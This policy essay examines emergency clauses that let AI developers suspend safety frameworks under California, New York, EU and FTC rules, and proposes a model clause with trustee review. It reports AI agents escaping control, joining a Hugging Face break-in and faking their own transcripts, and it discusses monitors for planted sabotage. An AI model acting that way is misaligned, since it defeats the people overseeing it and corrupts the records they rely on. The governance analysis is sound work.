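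The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* differs from California's SB 53 in ways that could matter in an emergency. It has no exception for conflicting federal contracts, although federal law could still override it. It creates an office in the Department of Financial Services that can write rules and add reporting requirements. The office could perhaps require developers to report a suspension within days, without waiting for the legislature. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days under SB 53.

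### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. They can show compliance by following a voluntary Code of Practice. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of that code requires signatories to implement their frameworks and to proceed with a model only if they have found its risks acceptable.

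A signatory that suspended its framework would therefore depart from the code. The code is not binding, so this would not automatically break the law, but the signatory would have to show that it was meeting the Act's requirements some other way. Signatories must also assess at least once a year how well they have followed their frameworks, and record any departures and the reasons for them.

Developers in the EU have less room than those in California to escape their commitments by amending their frameworks. The developer must explain each change in a changelog, keep the framework up to the state of the art, and give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming the change. It must still find the risks acceptable before going ahead. It writes the criteria for acceptable risk, so it could loosen them, but it would have to justify the new ones to a regulator.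 These rules have no exception for emergencies, and the derogation in Article 46 of the Act covers high-risk systems, not general-purpose models.

The European Commission, which alone enforces these duties, can fine a developer 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But LawAI notes that the Act may not cover models that a company uses only internally, and a suspension during development would apply to those models. OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face break-in, but it didn't report a May 2026 incident in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a software registry, with hundreds of packages.

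### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices anywhere in the United States. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. The FTC might have a case if a developer secretly switched off a safeguard that it was still advertising, but announcing the suspension would remove most of the deception.

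A developer that amended its policy before departing from it would usually be safe. But in 2004 the FTC brought a case against Gateway Learning, which had promised not to share its customers' personal information. The company later rewrote its privacy policy and applied the new version to information it had already collected. The FTC called this unfair, and Gateway settled. A business that had bought access to a model because of a specific security promise could make a similar complaint. The law on deception applies much less well to someone whom the model harmed but who had never read the policy or bought the product.

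The FTC's governing statute has no emergency defence. However, a practice is not unfair if its benefits outweigh the harm, so a developer could argue that loosening a safeguard saved lives. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first offence. It has to obtain an order, then seek penalties if the company breaks it. The FTC is also a poor judge of an exception that the White House wants, because President Trump dismissed its two Democratic commissioners in March 2025.

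| Law | Is suspending a framework a breach? | Does amending it first help? | Emergency defence | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Yes, unless the framework allows it | Yes | None, but gives way to conflicting federal contracts | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, from 2027 | Yes, unless the framework allows it | Yes | None | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act and code | Of the code; of the Act if risks are not properly reduced | Only if risks remain acceptable | None for frameworks | 3% of turnover or €15 million, if higher |
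| FTC's statute | Only if deceptive or unfair | Usually | None, though benefits count | Usually an order before any fine |

### California's case against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over the Hugging Face break-in. The case may show how much an outside reviewer can find out, although OpenAI had not claimed an emergency. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Bonta relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law. The Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, so it might apply to a broken safety promise that SB 53 does not cover.

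Bonta alleges that OpenAI ignored warning signs, monitored its experiments poorly and misled the public about its safety practices. Huo (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* that Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable". According to the complaint, OpenAI also admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, although it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

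OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the state was singling out one company over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He pointed to the detailed technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). No court has ruled on the allegations. The public might never have learned of the gap between 80 and 27 without an investigation, though the gap does not prove that OpenAI hid anything it had a duty to disclose.

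Bonta wants penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and its business. If a court counted 80 incidents once for each defendant, the penalties would total only $400,000. His other requests could cost OpenAI far more. He wants it to give up any profits from the alleged violations, and he wants a judge to order changes to its practices. OpenAI would find such an order harder to escape than its own framework, because it could not amend the order by itself.

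The state acted slowly for an emergency. Bonta announced his investigation in September, about two months after the break-in, and sued two months later.

### Auditors and assessors

A professional reviewer could move faster than a court. Six companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31 under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) lists the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Minimum standards for their internal controls are not due until a month later, so the first auditors may start work before they know what to check. A company can also leave the accord, since it is voluntary, and auditors have a reason not to offend the company that hires them.

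Anthropic's rules for reviewing its Risk Reports protect reviewers' independence fairly well. Reviewers may not have a financial stake in the company, and Anthropic says they should not depend entirely on work from it and similar companies. They see nearly all of the report and may publish their criticisms. But Anthropic requires a full review only when the report covers a model that could automate AI research and the public version omits information that an outside researcher would consider important. In other cases, the Long-Term Benefit Trust can ask for one.

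The timing makes this review a poor check on an emergency decision. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days, by which time the company may already have acted. Anthropic says it will work toward finishing the review before the board and the Trust consider the report, and may later require this.

OpenAI's embedded assessors, outsiders who work inside the company, could respond sooner because they would not have to wait for a report. They might also notice if staff had switched off a monitor. However, people who work alongside a company's staff for months may come to share their views. OpenAI could also end the assessors' access during a dispute, unless a law or contract guaranteed it. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) presents independent assessments as a protection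 against blind spots, but in its Frontier Governance Framework, the company wrote only that it "may" seek advice from outside experts.

Outside investigators can help establish what happened, as METR did after the Hugging Face break-in. It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another and about 700 had joined the attack. Some agents had also faked their own transcripts, according to LawAI, so a reviewer who relied on those records alone could have been misled.

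### Employees

Employees are often the first to know that a company has set a safeguard aside. SB 53 protects staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a catastrophic danger or a violation of SB 53. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with power over the problem. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. The late amendments removed these protections for contractors, and the RAISE Act has no equivalent protections.

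A dispute at OpenAI shows how hard it is to judge such a dismissal from outside. On October 9, 2026, the company announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports both accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the researchers broke its rules on sensitive information, and that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job.

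OpenAI legitimately needs such rules, since a careless disclosure could help someone steal a model or attack its safeguards. The researchers' complaint is still worrying, because a company can use the same rules to keep an outside evaluator from learning too much. The three said in a letter that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. The messages could have that effect even if OpenAI had good grounds to fire them.

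SB 53's list of protected recipients does not include outside evaluators. An employee who believed the company had invented an emergency would be safer telling the attorney general than telling METR, even if METR could understand the evidence better. Anthropic's policy offers slightly more protection in one respect. The company promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns publicly, but this does not allow them to reveal confidential information.

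### Speed, secrecy and expertise

Developers can give the same reasons as governments for leaving the decision to them, including the need for speed. That is a good reason to let a developer act before a reviewer has finished, at least if the developer can reverse the action. A hospital under cyberattack can't wait for a 30-day review. But review can be much faster than that. In 2024, South Korean lawmakers voted against martial law less than three hours after it was declared, even though some had to climb fences to reach the parliament building. The need for speed is also a weak reason to avoid review afterwards.

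The argument for secrecy is stronger for AI than it was during the pandemic. Publishing how a model found a new flaw in a browser could help attackers exploit the flaw. Reviewers can see such evidence privately, though. Britain lets a special tribunal hear secret intelligence about terrorism suspects, with security-cleared lawyers to argue the suspects' side. Those lawyers generally can't discuss the secret evidence with the suspect, who may be the only person able to explain it. A closed hearing would disadvantage a developer less, because the developer already knows the evidence. The main drawback is that the public has to trust the reviewer.

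The strongest argument for deferring to developers is their expertise, since few judges could tell whether a model's safeguards are adequate. But a reviewer doesn't always need that expertise. The Belmarsh judges found that the government's actions didn't match its reasons, and a reviewer could check a developer for the same mismatch. If a company said that emergency responders needed a model without cyber filters and then removed the filters for every paying customer, a reviewer could see that the company had gone further than its stated reason justified.

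An outside reviewer may know more than the developer about some relevant questions. A developer usually knows little about a rival's safeguards, whereas an evaluator such as METR can work with several companies. The evaluator's confidentiality agreements might prevent it from using what it learned at one company to judge another's claim, so the companies would have to agree to allow this before an emergency arose.

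## What would a sound emergency clause say?

A short clause in a developer's safety framework could set out who may declare an emergency, who reviews it and when it ends. Several proposals cover parts of this.

### Existing proposals

The closest thing to a sound emergency clause is in METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), which appeared a week after Anthropic's first policy. METR, then called ARC Evals, had advised Anthropic on that policy. METR suggested that a developer could keep building stronger models without adequate safeguards if it believed that other developers' work posed unacceptable risks. The developer would first have to exhaust other ways of preventing those risks, including intensive campaigning for regulation. It would then have to tell its employees, its board and state authorities that it was invoking the clause and that its own work was no longer safe.

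OpenAI's competitor clause takes almost the opposite approach, because it lets OpenAI lower its safeguards only if OpenAI judges that doing so adds no meaningful risk. METR's version describes the danger more honestly, and few executives would sign such a statement lightly. But METR left the decision to the developer, set no end date, and did not require the developer to show that continuing would make anyone safer.

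METR's later *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is sample text for developers that must comply with European and Californian rules. It has sections on responding to serious incidents and updating the framework, but none on suspending it. METR does not present the draft as a recommendation.

In *Responsible Scaling*, Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues (2024) noted that Anthropic's first policy hardly mentioned contact with governments outside its emergency clause. They wanted companies to alert the authorities before an emergency, at a specific and much lower level of danger, and to have outsiders verify individual test results. Officials who already knew a developer's models would be better able to judge its claim of an emergency.

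*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) proposes making safety frameworks part of China's emergency system, which runs from prevention to recovery. The paper is about preventing disasters caused by AI, not suspending safeguards. But the Chinese guidelines it describes call for providers of AI services to assess their own response after an emergency, which Anthropic's 2023 clause did not require.

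In *The Law of Stop*, the law professor Oren Perez (2026) studied how people stop AI systems that are causing harm. Of the forty laws, standards and other instruments he examined, only seven contained binding requirements on stopping a system. None fully explained what evidence to preserve or when the system could start again. He proposes a duty to maintain the ability to stop AI agents, and guaranteed access to evidence for independent evaluators. A developer that suspends a safeguard needs similar rules on evidence and on how to restore the safeguard.

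### A model clause

The clause below is an illustration, not an existing standard. It assumes the developer has seven trustees with no financial stake in the company, like those of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and a contract with an outside reviewer. Other numbers might work as well.

| Subject | Text | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An emergency exists only if many people face imminent death or serious injury, the company's safeguards are hindering the response, and loosening them would reduce the overall danger. Competition alone is not an emergency. | A frightening event does not justify loosening a safeguard that has nothing to do with it. |
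| Declaration | The chief executive may request a suspension. Only the trustees may declare one, by four votes out of seven, after a public agency that will not use the model has confirmed the danger in writing. If lives are at immediate risk, the chief executive may act alone for up to 72 hours, but only in ways the company can reverse. | People who gain freedom from an emergency have a reason to exaggerate it. |
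| Scope | Each declaration names one model, the people who may use it and the safeguards it loosens. | The reviewer can then check whether the company has gone further than it needed to. |
| Protected safeguards | Nobody may suspend the security of model weights, the monitoring of models for attempts to escape human control or the standards for that monitoring, the ability to shut a model down, record-keeping, or staff reporting channels. | A failure of these safeguards could be irreversible or could hide other failures. |
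| Notice | The company gives the reviewer its evidence within 24 hours of loosening any safeguard. The reviewer publishes an opinion within seven days. If it finds no emergency, the suspension ends unless five trustees vote to continue it. | Criticism is most useful while the company can still change course. |
| Publication | Within 72 hours, the company publishes what it has loosened, for whom and until when. With the reviewer's consent, it may withhold evidence that would help an attacker, but for no more than a year. | Secrecy should protect the public, not the company's reputation. |
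| Expiry | A suspension ends after 30 days, or once further training has added 5% to the computing power used to train the model, whichever comes first. | Those who want to keep an exception should have to argue for it again. |
| Renewal | The trustees may renew a suspension for 30 days if they have new evidence, by five votes the first time and six after that. | The longer an emergency lasts, the more time the company has had to find another solution. |
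| Amendment | Nobody may loosen the framework or this clause during a suspension. At other times, a change that loosens either takes effect 60 days after publication. | Executives could otherwise delete a safeguard more easily than suspend it. |
| Restoration | When a suspension ends, the company restores the previous safeguards, completes any tests it skipped and ends special access. It publishes a review within 60 days, including the reviewer's comments. | The effects of an exception can otherwise outlast it. |

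The company should put the clause in its charter or in a contract with the trustees, so that the board cannot repeal it alone.

A 24-hour deadline is demanding but not unusual. As Zhang and colleagues note, California already requires developers to report within 24 hours any incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The EU's code of practice allows two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

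OpenAI has also accepted limits on secrecy. In November 2026 it agreed to let six people from Apollo Research work inside the company for four months. Apollo tests whether AI models secretly work against their developers. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls Apollo's right to publicly explain the limits of its work essential to the agreement. Under terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable.

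One of those terms would work badly in an emergency. Apollo may not publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer told the reviewer that someone had switched off a monitor, the company could delay publication by declining to confirm it. The model clause therefore gives the reviewer the company's evidence directly, and the contract should also let the reviewer check the company's logs.

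### One crisis under three texts

A hypothetical developer's best model can do most of the work of the company's research staff. Under the developer's rules, the model may not help build its successor until the company's monitors catch at least 98 of 100 planted attempts at sabotage. In the latest test, they caught 88. The developer also needs three more weeks to test the model for misuse before anyone outside the company may use it.

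That day, newspapers report that a rival state is weeks away from automating AI research. An intelligence agency confirms the report in writing. The agency adds that the state is already breaking into hospital and power company networks, and that people are likely to die if the attacks continue.

The chief executive wants the model to start work on its successor immediately. She also wants to give the national cyber-defence agency a version without cyber filters, so its staff can find and fix the flaws the attackers are using. On day 20, the intelligence agency concludes that the state is at least six months from automating AI research. By then, the cyber-defence agency has fixed the most dangerous flaws.

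The table shows what could happen if the developer had adopted Anthropic's 2023 clause, section 4.3 of OpenAI's framework or the model clause.

| Day | Anthropic's 2023 clause | OpenAI's section 4.3 | Model clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | After consulting officials and the Trust, the board approves both requests. The company publishes the new policy and as much of its case as it considers possible. | Leadership cannot invoke the section, so there is nothing to publish or end. | The trustees approve the agency's access by four votes. Nobody may approve the work on a successor. The reviewer receives the evidence within 24 hours. |
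| 7 | Nobody has to decide or publish anything. Both exceptions continue. | No change. | The company has already published the terms of access. The reviewer publishes its opinion, which could end the access. |
| 30 | Both exceptions continue, despite the new intelligence. | No change. | The trustees do not renew the suspension. Access without filters ends, and the company restores its safeguards. |
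| 90 | The board and the Trust receive a quarterly report. Both exceptions continue. | No change. | The company publishes its review. |

Under Anthropic's 2023 clause, the board could reasonably conclude on day 1 that the state's recklessness makes a global catastrophe likely and imminent. It could also argue that both requests would help the defence, because a stronger successor might eventually protect people too.

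Other parts of Anthropic's 2023 policy might have prompted a review. The company had to test its models every three months, and the Responsible Scaling Officer had to report to the board and the Trust every quarter, so by day 90 someone would probably have pointed out that the original reason no longer applied. But these duties were also part of the policy, so the board could have loosened them on day 1.

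OpenAI's stricter trigger prevents a mistake here. Suppose the model has reached the Critical level for self-improvement, where OpenAI's framework calls for a halt to development. OpenAI's leadership could not invoke Section 4.3, because the section does not cover forecasts and the rival state has not yet built its model. If the state had succeeded on day 21, the leadership could have invoked the section only after confirming what was happening inside a secret government laboratory and judging that a second self-improving model would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. If it had invoked the section, the exception would still be in force on day 90.

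Section 4.3 does not help the cyber-defence agency, but a developer's ordinary rules might. OpenAI's framework lists restricting a model to trusted users as a possible safeguard, and Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed vetted users access if the company could grant it safely. In this crisis, the model clause covers only the three weeks before the misuse tests are complete.

The model clause does not allow the chief executive's other request, because the monitors are not reliable enough. Suppose the AI model attempted sabotage ten times while building its successor, and the monitors had an independent 88% chance of catching each attempt. Their chance of missing at least one would be 1 − 0.88¹⁰, or about 72%. At the required 98%, it would be about 18%. The developer can still assign its best engineers and more computing power to improving the monitors, which would let the research go ahead without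 a suspension.

### Objections to the clause

The seven trustees, like directors, can meet within hours, but in a crisis developers sometimes have to act even faster. Anthropic had 90 minutes to take Fable 5 offline in June 2026, according to an Axios report that Perez cites. The outside agency is more likely than the trustees to cause a delay, because intelligence officials may need days to agree on a written assessment or may refuse to provide one. The chief executive's 72-hour power helps if lives are at immediate risk and the company can reverse the action.

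The objection succeeds when an action is both urgent and irreversible. For example, the developer might need to let its model destroy data on other people's servers to stop a runaway AI system from spreading. A chief executive who couldn't wait for the trustees would have to break the rule openly and accept the consequences, as Gross suggests officials should.

A hostile state could also exploit the clause by planting false evidence of a breakthrough to provoke the developer into loosening its safeguards. The agency's confirmation makes this harder, though intelligence agencies also make mistakes. The state could learn from the public notice that the developer had removed some filters, but it would still need access to the unfiltered model, and the rules on protecting the weights would remain in force.

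A harder concern to answer is that a rival would know in advance what the developer would refuse to do. If the developer will not let a poorly monitored model build its successor, a state that doesn't care about monitoring could overtake the developer. METR's proposal would let the developer continue in some such cases, provided it admitted that its work was unsafe.

The disagreement is about whether a second self-improving model would protect people or add to the danger. A developer whose monitors miss 12% of planted sabotage has little reason to expect to control such a model. But if the monitors caught 97% and the first country to automate AI research would gain a lasting military advantage, refusing to proceed could be the more dangerous choice. In that case, the objection to the model clause succeeds. Under the clause, the trustees could not lower the monitoring standard even if all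 seven agreed. Letting them do so would create an exception to the safeguard that a developer in a race is most likely to want to drop.

Another objection is that no company would adopt the clause alone, because its executives would give up power to trustees and outsiders while their competitors kept theirs. Many developers also lack a firm rule to suspend, so they don't need an emergency clause. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve developers on whether they had a policy to halt development when their safeguards were inadequate. Eight scored 25% or less, and none scored more than 50%.

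Developers have shown some interest in acting together. In July 2026, 1,293 employees of frontier AI companies called for an international capacity to control how fast AI research is automated. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedded evaluators and coordinated checks on models' capabilities. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed his proposal the same day, according to Perez. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* also calls for collective action by developers, combined with government measures to change their incentives.

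But developers may not carry out a proposal they endorse. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the company's pilot as much more restrictive. The objection therefore mostly holds against the full clause, at least until several developers adopt it together or a law requires it. A single company could still adopt the rules on notice, publication, expiry and review, which require little of it unless it suspends a safeguard.

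The final objection is that a government could override the clause, which is right if the government has the legal authority to do so. But an order to restrict a model, like the one Anthropic received in June 2026, would rarely conflict with a clause that limits only the loosening of safeguards. According to Perez, Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

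The clause would matter more when officials asked a developer to loosen its safeguards than when they ordered it to. OpenAI delayed the general release of GPT-5.6 after a White House request, and another administration might ask a company just as informally to remove a filter. Under the model clause, the chief executive could not agree unless the trustees declared an emergency. The developer could add a rule for binding orders, requiring it to ask for the order and its legal basis in writing, inform the reviewer unless the law forbade it, and restore the safeguard as soon as the order ended.
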